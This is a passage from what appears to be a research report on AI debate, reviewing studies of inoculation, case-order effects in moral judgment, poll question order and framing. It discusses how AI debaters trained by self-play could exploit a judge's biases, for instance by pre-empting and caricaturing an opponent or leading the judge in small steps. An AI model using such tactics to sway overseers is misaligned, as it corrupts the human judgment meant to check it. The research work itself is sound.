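If a judge decides within the hour, it hardly matters that the effect of an early refutation fades. It would matter if the aim were her reflective verdict, because the refutation could influence what she accepts for a week or two and then lose its effect, while the conclusions she reached under its influence remain.

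### Admitting a weak point first

A speaker can also reveal something damaging about her own side before her opponent does. Lawyers call this *stealing thunder*. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it in 1993 with simulated criminal and civil trials. In one version of the criminal trial nobody mentioned a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in another the defence mentioned it before the prosecutor did. The fact did less harm when the defence brought it up first. Their analysis suggested that this was because a lawyer who volunteers bad news seems more credible.

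O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis seems at first to conflict with the finding that admitting a damaging fact can help a defendant. He compared *one-sided messages*, which give only the speaker's case, with *two-sided messages*, which also mention opposing arguments. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they refuted the opposing arguments. When they mentioned those arguments without refuting them, they were generally less persuasive than one-sided messages, with advertising as a partial exception.

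The difference probably depends on whether the audience would otherwise have learned of the weakness. In most studies of one-sided messages, no opponent speaks afterwards, so an objection the speaker leaves out may never occur to the audience. In the trials, the prosecutor was going to reveal the fact anyway, so the defence could only choose who mentioned it first. A debater with a capable opponent is in the defence's position. She gains by raising a weakness her opponent will certainly find and by keeping quiet about one her opponent may miss.

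Lumsdaine and Janis reported in 1953 that two-sided messages also protect people against later attacks, but their messages both supported a claim and dealt with objections, so it was unclear which part gave the protection. In McGuire's experiment on truisms, the supporting part added nothing when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but it added a good deal when the attack used new ones. A first speaker who is confident about what her opponent will say should therefore concentrate on refutation, while one who is guessing should also build up her own case.

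### Protection for true and false beliefs alike

Ordinary inoculation can protect a belief whether or not it is true. McGuire wrote his messages as propaganda, with purported facts, and told the students so afterwards. His refutations protected the belief that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, which health authorities no longer recommend. A speaker with a false case can refute a weak version of a true objection, and on this theory her audience should then resist the real one.

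Some psychologists have tried to avoid this by teaching people to recognise manipulative techniques, without defending any particular claim. In the browser game *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player takes the role of a fake-news producer and gains followers with tricks such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about false COVID-19 stories. If players learn to spot such tricks wherever they occur, they should become better at telling true from false, and the training should not favour either side of a dispute in advance.

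Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that earlier studies of these games had not shown this. Most of those studies asked people to rate headlines before and after playing, and reported that fake headlines lost credibility. That drop could mean that players had become better at telling true headlines from fake ones (*discrimination*), or that they had become more suspicious of every headline (a change in *response bias*).

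An invented example shows how easily the two look alike. Suppose a group believes 90 of 100 true headlines and 50 of 100 fake ones. One standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of fake headlines believed)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The measure assumes that the perceived truth of both kinds of headline follows bell curves of equal width.

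| | True headlines believed | Fake headlines believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 90 | 50 | 1.28 |
| Afterwards, if players are only more suspicious | 78 | 31 | 1.27 |
| Afterwards, if players are better at telling them apart | 90 | 31 | 1.78 |

In the middle row, belief in fake headlines falls by 19 and belief in true ones by only 12, but d′ is the same apart from rounding, so the players are no better at telling the two apart. They demand more evidence before believing any headline, and belief in fake headlines falls further because more of them were near the borderline. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham criticise earlier researchers for reading unequal drops like these as better judgment.

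A reanalysis of the raw data from five papers used a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumption. It runs from 0.5, for someone guessing, to 1, for someone who always rates true headlines above fake ones. In eight experiments with one of the games, discrimination improved by a d of 0.17. In five control conditions, where people played Tetris or nothing, it improved by 0.09, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.61). Suspicion rose by 0.57 after the games and by 0.16 in the controls, a significant difference (p = 0.012).

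The largest dataset, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, did show a gain in discrimination, from 0.88 to 0.91. It had no control group, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain to the choice of headlines. They argue that the true headlines were so obviously reliable that the players' new suspicion hardly affected them, while the fake ones were ambiguous. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact, and eight experiments are too few to rule out a modest real improvement. In another dataset, the added suspicion had disappeared nine weeks after the game.

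Several of the theory's proponents have since replied. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) separated discrimination from response bias in 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination and that neither made people more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford notes that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so pooling them won't remove any flaw they share, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot. He also points to an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which collected new data and found more scepticism without better discrimination. He has become more inclined to think that inoculation works, but does not regard the matter as settled.

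A broader review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and accurate information more credible (d = 0.20), so they had not become more suspicious in general. However, they were not significantly less willing to share misinformation. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that people recognise manipulative techniques better when a researcher asks them to look, but this does not show that they will notice them unprompted while scrolling. A debate judge is closer to the prompted case, because her task is to look for bad arguments.

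*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* bears more directly on whether inoculation helps people recognise falsehoods in general or only those from one side. It reports exploratory tests with true and false statements, some supporting climate action and others arguing for delay. People inoculated with a message about accuracy got slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delay (δ = 0.11), but no better at judging false statements in favour of climate action. They didn't become more suspicious of true statements on either side, which counts against the worry that inoculation makes people more sceptical in general.

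The distinction between discrimination and suspicion matters more in a debate than it does for news. A reader who becomes suspicious of all headlines believes both true and false ones less, which favors no particular party. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading content on social media had this effect. In a debate, one of the parties gives the warning. If the first speaker warns the judge about misleading arguments and this only makes her more suspicious, it may hurt the second speaker most, because he speaks next. If the warning improves her discrimination, it helps whichever side is telling the truth, even if that is the opponent of the speaker who gave it.

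### The first speaker's guess and the second speaker's answer

Suppose Alice opens a debate on the car ban and Bob replies. Alice can describe Bob's case to the judge before he does, so she can present it in its weakest form. But she has to guess what he will say, and if statements are short, every sentence on a wrong guess leaves less room for her own case. McGuire's single-session results suggest that refuting arguments Bob doesn't use wouldn't help her. The pooled results of Banas and Rains are more favourable to her, although many of the pooled studies tested beliefs hours or days later.

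Bob knows what Alice said, so he can quote it, and if she refuted a caricature, he can show the judge how it differs from his real argument. Irving and colleagues are counting on this kind of exchange when they suppose that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Bob can also drop the argument Alice attacked and use another. That may be good tactics, but if the dropped argument was the true and important one, the judge never hears it from the person best placed to defend it.

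Self-play probably strengthens the first speaker's hand. Human debaters often misjudge what the other side will say, but an AI system trained against copies of itself has every chance to learn which replies its opponent prefers. Its guesses should improve with training, and with them the value of speaking first. (If both sides wrote their openings at the same time, neither could react to the other's, though both could still guess.)

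Pre-emption also makes it harder to measure the judge's own bias by swapping the order of fixed speeches. If Alice's speech predicts what Bob will claim, it makes no sense after Bob has spoken. An experimenter has to cut such passages, so the measured order gap leaves out whatever Alice gained from them. If the debaters instead write new speeches for each position, the gap includes both the judge's bias and the effect of how each side used its position. Running both versions would separate the two. For example, if the gap were 14 points with new speeches and 5 points with fixed ones, about 9 points would come from how the debaters used their positions. Better-trained debaters could increase that part even if the judge stayed the same.

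## How earlier cases and questions change later moral judgments

Swapping the speeches in a debate measures only the effect of order within that debate. The judge may also have decided several other cases that morning, and a debater can ask her about a different case first. A supporter of the car ban might begin by asking whether it was right to ban smoking in restaurants. Her answer adds no information about cars, but she may want to stay consistent with it. Researchers have studied this kind of influence most closely with two imaginary accidents involving a runaway trolley.

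### The switch and the footbridge

A trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. In the *switch case*, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge case*, which Judith Jarvis Thomson added in 1976, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people accept turning the switch and reject pushing the person.

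The *Doctrine of the Double Effect*, one well-known justification for treating the cases differently, holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The person on the bridge is a means because his body stops the trolley, whereas the harm to the person on the side track is a side effect because the rescue would work just as well if that track were empty. Philosophers disagree about the doctrine and often use judgments about cases like these as evidence for or against it. If the order in which people read the cases affects their judgments, it may also affect this evidence.

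The switch case is much easier to influence. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) had people rate their agreement with turning the switch from −5 to +5. The average was 2.9 when people read the case first and 1.5 when they had already judged two cases in which saving five dying people meant killing a healthy one, by a brain scan or by taking his organs. Ratings of those two cases hardly changed with the order. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed these data and found the drop for the switch statistically significant. They also describe a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, in which 94% of people accepted turning the switch when that case came first and 78% when it came after the footbridge. Acceptance of the push was 48% in one order and 46% in the other.

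Wiegmann and his colleagues then tried to maximize the effect. They wrote five stories about Karl, a railway employee who can save three workers by doing something that kills one bystander. The stories ran from pushing a person off a bridge to the ordinary switch, with three actions in between, so that each differed only a little from the next. Fifty people judged them one at a time, on a scale from 1 (Karl should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should). Half started with the push and half with the switch.

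The switch case had an average rating of 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, while the push case averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 25 people who read the switch case first, 17 thought Karl should turn the switch, while 17 of the 25 who read it last thought he should not. In a separate pilot study, students who judged only the switch case gave it an average of 4.45. This is close to the rating from people who read it first, so the earlier stories lowered the ratings from those who read it last.

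Of the twenty people who began by rejecting the push, only three ended by approving of the switch. Of the seventeen who began by approving of the switch, eleven had changed to disapproval by the time they reached the push. People carried a "no" forward much more readily than a "yes". Wiegmann and colleagues think the effect was so strong because each story differed only slightly from the next, though they did not vary the size of these steps to check. If they are right, a debater could start with an outrageous case and lead the judge to the disputed one in steps too small for her to object to.

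The paper offers two possible explanations for the asymmetry. One is that people feel they must justify forbidding an action but not permitting one. Someone who forbids the push may settle on a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which then rules out every later action. Someone who permits the switch needs no reason, so has none to apply to later cases. The other is that pushing someone to his death may provoke a strong emotion that earlier judgments can't easily change, while the switch provokes a weaker one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

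On the first explanation, the people who carried their "no" forward did what moral philosophers recommend by finding a principle and applying it consistently. But most people who began with the switch did not find that principle, or found it only later, although they read the same five stories.

### Testing professional philosophers

One might expect people who think about such cases for a living to be steadier. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with people who had no advanced degree, using three types of case:

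- **Double effect:** cases modelled on the switch and the footbridge.
- **Moral luck:** people who behave identically with different results, such as two drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody.
- **Action and omission:** for example, snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, or failing to offer him your own.

"Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports order effects of similar size among philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Two of its cases were versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person is pushed into the vehicle's path to save five others, and in the other, the vehicle is switched onto a track where it kills one person instead of five. When the push case came first, 73% of the philosophers gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 54% when the switch case came first. Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics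 were no less affected by order overall.

More surprisingly, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle at the end of the questionnaire. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect of saving several. Anyone who answers "worse" accepts the Doctrine of the Double Effect. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had read the push case first.

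The order of the moral luck cases also mattered. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when both pairs of cases came in the order that makes people see a difference, compared with 28% when both came in the order that makes the cases look alike. For ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. Everyone had read every case by that point, so Horne and Livengood would call these differences genuine ordering effects.

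Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers' judgments about the cases depended partly on the order, and that they then chose a principle that fitted those judgments. The order of the trolley cases made no difference to non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine, and he suspects that many of them never connected the abstract question with the stories. On this reading, philosophical training enabled people to bring their principles into line with their judgments, and this spread the order effect from the judgments to the principles.

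That would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, which consists of this kind of adjustment. A person who revises her principles to fit her judgments can reach a coherent view that still depends on which case she read first.

The evidence for this was less consistent than the headline figures suggest. The philosophers' answers followed the order for the principles about double effect and moral luck but not for the one about actions and omissions, while non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern. The order of the moral luck cases also contributed to the gap between 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that it would affect the double effect principle, so the experiment needed to be repeated.

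### Expertise, stable opinions and a pause for thought

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read, in random order, the switch case and either the push case or a *drop* case, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the vehicle's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

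| Case | Average badness when first | Average badness when second | Size of the order effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

When the switch came first, people on average thought turning it was mildly good. When it came after the push, they thought it was neither good nor bad, or slightly bad. Ratings of the push also moved a little towards the milder rating of the switch. Wiegmann and colleagues had found no change in ratings of the push with 50 people, but a shift this small is hard to detect without hundreds. Order therefore seems to affect judgments of both cases, but the switch more than the push.

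The order also changed whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% rated the switch and the push the same, compared with 45% when the push came first. For the switch and the drop, the shares were 46% with the switch first and 70% in the other order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several conditions that might have reduced the effect of order on philosophers. They asked half of all participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine other versions of the case, and showed this group the question only after a 15-second delay. The median time rose from 49 to 98 seconds on the opening scenario and from 34 to 66 on the next. Only 39% of the reflective group rated the two cases alike, against 54% of the others. This shift towards seeing a difference occurred whichever case came first, but the effect of order was no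 smaller.

Knowledge of the subject didn't reduce order effects either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share rating the cases alike rose from 26% when the switch case came first to 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, because there were only 99 of them and the researchers made many such comparisons.

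Participants also answered two questions in which the wording changed. In one, a disease would kill 800 people. Programme A was certain to save 200, while Programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some people read the same options described by how many would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the text spoke of people who "die" and 32% when it spoke of people "saved". For the other academics the shares were 83% and 43%. (The next section deals with why wording has this power.)

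The other question, about a nuclear accident, used the opposite wording. Preferences were closer to an even split than when people saw the same wording first, so their answer to one question had also affected their answer to the next. Philosophers who were familiar with framing effects, or claimed expertise in them, responded to the wording as strongly as other philosophers.

The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between philosophers and other academics. In one analysis, order affected philosophers' trolley ratings slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). So philosophers are at best slightly steadier than other academics. The result for reflection is narrower, because a minute and a half with an instruction to think about both sides is far from ideal reflection, and nobody argued with the participants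 or told them about the order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect someone like Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the problem, to change her view with the order of the cases. They claim only that they have found no level of expertise at which the effects are smaller.

### The principles did not follow

Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the carry-over to principles in 2015. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect when the switch case came first and 62% endorsed it otherwise. Chance easily explains this difference, and it runs opposite to the expected direction. Among the other academics, more endorsed the doctrine when the push or drop case came first (58% against 51%). They had found the same pattern among non-philosophers in 2012 and have no explanation for it.

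Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changes to the questionnaire may have affected the results. The 2015 version put the disease and nuclear problems between the trolley cases and the principles, left out the moral luck cases, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the earlier research were in the condition closest to the original, too few to tell whether the 2012 effect was real.

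The case philosophers had read did affect their answers to a later question, which asked whether it is better or worse to harm one person in a personal, face-to-face way when doing so helps several others. Of those who had read the drop case, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read the push case. This is not an order effect, because the two groups had read different material.

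Order therefore has a well-established effect on judgments about cases, at least for the trolley problem, but it is uncertain whether the effect extends to general principles. The debate judge's verdict on one case may well depend on the case before it, but there is no solid evidence yet that the order of a morning's cases changes the principles she would defend afterwards.

### What the tests can show

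Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* responds to the 2012 study by arguing that a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember her opinion when she answers such a questionnaire, not work it out again. Rini compares her to Peter Singer, who has argued for more than forty years that people who would save a drowning child should also help the distant poor. If somebody asks him about it at a conference, he won't stop to consult his intuitions. A remembered answer can't depend on which case the questionnaire printed first, whether or not the answer is any good.

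So the order effect itself needs explaining. Some respondents might have misreported their degrees or skimmed the text, but Rini finds other explanations more plausible. Some philosophers may never have formed an opinion on these cases, and others may know that their opinions waver. Neither group is a problem for moral philosophy, in her view, unless its members also build theories on those judgments. Rawls's method already excludes judgments that are hesitant or unstable. Rini also stresses how many people the effect leaves out. The results for the doctrine imply that about 42% of philosophers, and 34% of ethicists, would have answered differently after the other order. (Like any figures drawn from a gap between groups, these are minimum shares.)

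The 2015 study partly answers Rini. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people whether their opinions were stable, and those who said yes were just as susceptible to order and framing effects. Rini replies that few professionals would call their own opinions "unstable" unless the questionnaire hinted that this was nothing to be ashamed of. That is a fair criticism of the survey, but it doesn't help a developer who needs steady judges. If people can't or won't report that their judgments waver, the developer can't rely on asking them and has to measure how much each person's answers change. The judges will also mostly lack the long-settled opinions that Rini's defence relies on, because debate is meant for questions that people have not yet worked out.

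In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann describe a later, large online study that tested laypeople and expert moral philosophers for five known biases, adapted to moral scenarios. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five people, and the question is worded in terms of either the people saved or the people killed. The experts were susceptible to some of the biases, though they sometimes did slightly better than laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this small advantage does not support the usual claim that philosophers' training protects their judgments. Their results concern wording and similar effects more than the order of cases, but they fit the 2015 finding that any benefit of expertise is small.

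Another objection is that the order changed people's answers but that this wasn't a mistake. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood point out that most of these experiments ask for a rating after each case, so they may be measuring updating effects. A participant may have learned from the footbridge case that saving more lives doesn't justify every means, and then reasonably applied this to the switch case.

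Schwitzgebel has replied that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything new about the trolley problem in a minute, and that everyone had read all the cases before answering the question about the doctrine. The first point is convincing for philosophers but not for the students in Wiegmann's experiment, who may never have thought about such cases before. The second depends on a result that did not replicate in 2015.

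An experimenter could settle much of this by letting people change their first rating after reading both cases. If people who start with the switch case then lower their rating of it to match the other group's, the original gap was a stage in learning. If the gap remains, two groups that read the same cases have drawn different conclusions, and at least one of them has not reached its reflective verdict. Wiegmann and colleagues deliberately prevented people from changing earlier ratings, so their experiment can't show which is true.

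Horne and Livengood also doubt that reading two short scenarios could have a lasting influence on a philosopher's beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says the problem is that opinions shift in different directions on different occasions. In debate training, the reward depends on the judge's verdict at the time, so even a temporary shift in the judge's opinion would affect what the agents learn.

### Question order in opinion polls

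Order effects also appear in opinion polls, where it is harder to argue that people have learned anything. In September 1997, Gallup asked roughly a thousand Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question but 3 points in answers to the second, though nobody had received new information about either man. The earlier question probably changed which facts people had in mind, or what they thought a fair answer would be.

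In 2014 Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and two colleagues found an exact regularity in effects of this kind, which they called the *QQ equality* (for "quantum question"). Under this equality, when people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who say yes to one and no to the other should be the same in either order. The table breaks down the Gallup answers of people who had an opinion on both men, so its percentages are a little higher than the ones above.

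| Answer | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore is | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is | 28.9% | 21.3% |

When the Clinton question came first, 22.2% of people (4.5% + 17.7%) gave different answers about the two men. When the Gore question came first, 22.5% (2.6% + 19.9%) did. The order moved about 7% of respondents from "neither" to "both" but barely changed the share of mixed answers.

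The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum theory, which Wang and her colleagues use as a model of judgment without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. They represent a person's state of mind as a vector ψ of length 1. A question is an operation A that keeps the part of ψ that corresponds to "yes", and 1 − A keeps the part that corresponds to "no". Applying A twice has the same effect as applying it once, so AA = A. Giving an answer changes the state, and the next question then acts on the changed state. The probability of answering yes to A and then no to B is the squared length of (1 − B)Aψ, which equals ⟨ψ, A(1 − B)Aψ⟩. Adding the operation for "no, then yes" gives

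A(1 − B)A + (1 − A)B(1 − A) = A − ABA + B − AB − BA + ABA = A + B − AB − BA

The result stays the same if A and B swap places, so the model predicts that the total share of mixed answers does not depend on the order. This prediction has no adjustable numbers, so it could easily have failed. Wang and her colleagues tested it against 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments, and it held up well.

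However, much simpler accounts also satisfy the equality. If a random 32% of people repeat their first answer and the rest report a fixed opinion, the equality holds exactly, because the repeaters never give mixed answers and the others give them equally often in both orders. In the table, 53.5% called Clinton honest and 76.2% called Gore honest when each man's question came first. Repetition by 32% of people predicts 60.8% for Clinton after Gore and 68.9% for Gore after Clinton, and the table shows 58.9% and 66.7%. With about 500 people in each half of the poll, differences of about two points are well within the margin of error. The equality would also hold if a fixed share of people always gave the second question the opposite answer to the first, so it doesn't show which mechanism produced the answers.

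The equality also assumes that nothing but the first question comes before the second. It failed in a poll about two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, where interviewers gave facts about each man just before asking about him. A debate gives the judge new arguments throughout, so an experimenter shouldn't expect the equality to hold for questions asked before and after a speech. It could hold for questions asked together at the end, such as whether each debater was honest. Even then, it would constrain only the mixed answers, and the share of judges who trust a given debater could still change with the order of the questions.

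## Framing the same facts in different words

The disease question in the 2015 survey of academics was a variant of one that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised decades earlier. Their original became the best-known demonstration that wording alone can change a choice.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that experts expect to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes:

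- **Programme A:** 200 people will be saved.
- **Programme B:** there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Another group of 155 read the same introduction and then chose between these:

- **Programme C:** 400 people will die.
- **Programme D:** there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Yet 72% chose the certain programme in the first group and 22% in the second. The 50-point gap implies that at least about half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

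Either choice can be reasonable. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a cautious person can take the certain one, and someone who can't accept 400 certain deaths can gamble. The problem is that many people would choose the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other, even though the outcomes are the same.

### Why the preference flips

In expected utility theory, the usual standard for rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Tversky and Kahneman had proposed a modified version, *prospect theory*, in which people value an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point that seems neutral to them. The word "saved" can lead readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" can lead them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

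Each additional gain or loss also matters a little less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. We can apply this to the disease problem by setting the value of x lives to x to the power 0.88 and using the stated probabilities without adjustment. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that exponent in 1992 from choices about money.

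| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (gains) | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Certain |
| Lives lost (losses) | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 | Risky |

The preferred option has the larger number in the first row and the smaller number in the second, where the numbers represent losses. Saving 600 people instead of 200 is three times as many but feels only about 2.6 times as good, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is less appealing than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is easier to accept than 400 for certain.

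The certain programme's value divided by the risky one's is 3^(1−a) for gains and 1.5^(1−a) for losses, where a is the exponent. Both ratios are above 1 for any a below 1, so the flip occurs across that whole range. If a equals 1, both ratios are 1 and wording makes no difference.

Curvature alone explains the strength of the preference less well. At 0.88 the two ratios are 1.14 and 1.05, which predicts a weaker preference in the version about deaths. The students' preference was slightly stronger there (78% against 72%), though a six-point difference between groups this small could easily be chance. Tversky and Kahneman also think people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which could strengthen the preference in that version. If a reader treats two-thirds as 0.6, the risky programme weighs 167 instead of 186 and becomes clearly preferable.

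In prospect theory, a loss also hurts more than an equal gain pleases. This doesn't affect the disease problem, because it multiplies both options in the second row by the same factor, but it does matter for prices. When legislators considered letting shops pass on the cost of credit cards, the card industry wanted the price difference called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". Customers are more willing to give up a discount than to pay a surcharge. A city that charges for driving into its centre has the same choice of words. It could charge €10 and take €4 off for small cars, or charge €6 and add €4 for large ones, and every driver would pay the same either way.

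### How large the effect is

Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing in risky choices pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 studies and found a moderate average effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) pooled 51 later studies with nearly 13,500 people and compared three kinds of framing. The effect size (d) was 0.44 both for risky choices like the disease problem and for *goal framing*, which stresses either what people gain by doing something or what they lose by not doing it. It was 0.26 for *attribute framing*, which describes a single thing by its good or bad side, such as an operation's survival or death rate.

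The original result was unusually large. Heilman and Miclea list several studies that did not reproduce the effect and others that found a smaller one. In the Many Labs project (2014), researchers repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, limited to moral questions on which one version stressed good outcomes and the other bad ones. Among experiments that showed each person one version, the average d was 0.50 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.57). If opinion is evenly balanced overall, that corresponds to about 61% support under one wording and 39% under the other. The effect did not differ significantly between students and non-students, or between online and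 laboratory studies. It was slightly larger for questions about life and death than for other moral questions (0.51 against 0.43), but this difference could also be due to chance.

Published studies probably overstate the effect. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the collection, and many results were only just statistically significant, which would be unlikely if journals published everything. McDonald and colleagues estimated the average without this bias by adding 93 hypothetical studies until the pattern of results was symmetrical. The corrected d was 0.22, or about 55% against 45%.

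For the disease problem, this correction looks too severe. The Many Labs researchers published their result from every sample, and it was well above 0.22. The non-philosophers' answers in the 2015 survey convert to a d of about 1.0. There is less evidence about other moral questions than one would expect from the number of participants, because about 85% of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, such as one with a different catastrophe. The modified versions had nearly the same effect as the original (0.53 against 0.54), but the average for the modified versions and all other scenarios together was only 0.46, so the other scenarios must have had a weaker effect. For a debate about a car ban, a developer should expect an effect closer to that of these other scenarios than to that of the disease problem.

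### Opposing frames on policy questions

Political scientists use the word "framing" more loosely. One campaigner presents the car ban as a matter of children's lungs, and another as a matter of people getting to work. These are different considerations rather than two descriptions of the same fact, and a voter who changes her mind after hearing one may have been reminded of something she cares about. It is more worrying if her opinion depends on which campaigner she happened to hear.

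Most early experiments gave each person only one frame. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out in 2004 that in real politics people usually hear both sides. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to say an extremist group should be free to hold a rally if they heard only about free speech, and less likely if they heard only about the danger of violence. Those who heard both tended to choose the answer that matched the values they already held.

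Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) qualified this result. They had one group rate how persuasive various frames were, then showed other people different combinations of strong and weak frames on topics including a plan to limit a city's growth. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other. A weak frame did not cancel a strong one, and repeating the weak frame helped little. Chong and Druckman warn that "strong" means only that people find a frame persuasive, and that a strong frame may rest on exaggeration or prejudice.

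In 2004, Druckman tested competing wordings of the disease problem and similar questions. Some people read one wording and then its opposite, while others discussed the problem in small groups before answering. Reading the opposite wording greatly reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it, as did discussion in groups whose members had read different versions. Discussion helped less when everyone in the group had read the same version, presumably because nobody could supply the other description.

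Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Overall, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on behaviour. In the more realistic studies, where frames competed, the effects were small. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that politicians' power to influence citizens through framing has limits, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars think.

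However, the average shift can hide how competing frames affect individuals. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Voters who read a frame or learned a party's position moved closer to the party they already supported, whichever side the frame or position favored. If supporters of opposing parties move apart by equal amounts, the average doesn't change. On an issue like that, a judge who hears two good debaters may become more confident in the view she already held.

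AI debate is well suited to competition between frames. If one description of the car ban helps Alice, Bob has a strong incentive to offer the judge another, because her gain is his loss. In a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others, so a particular wording won't inevitably influence them. A capable opponent makes this reframing much more likely.

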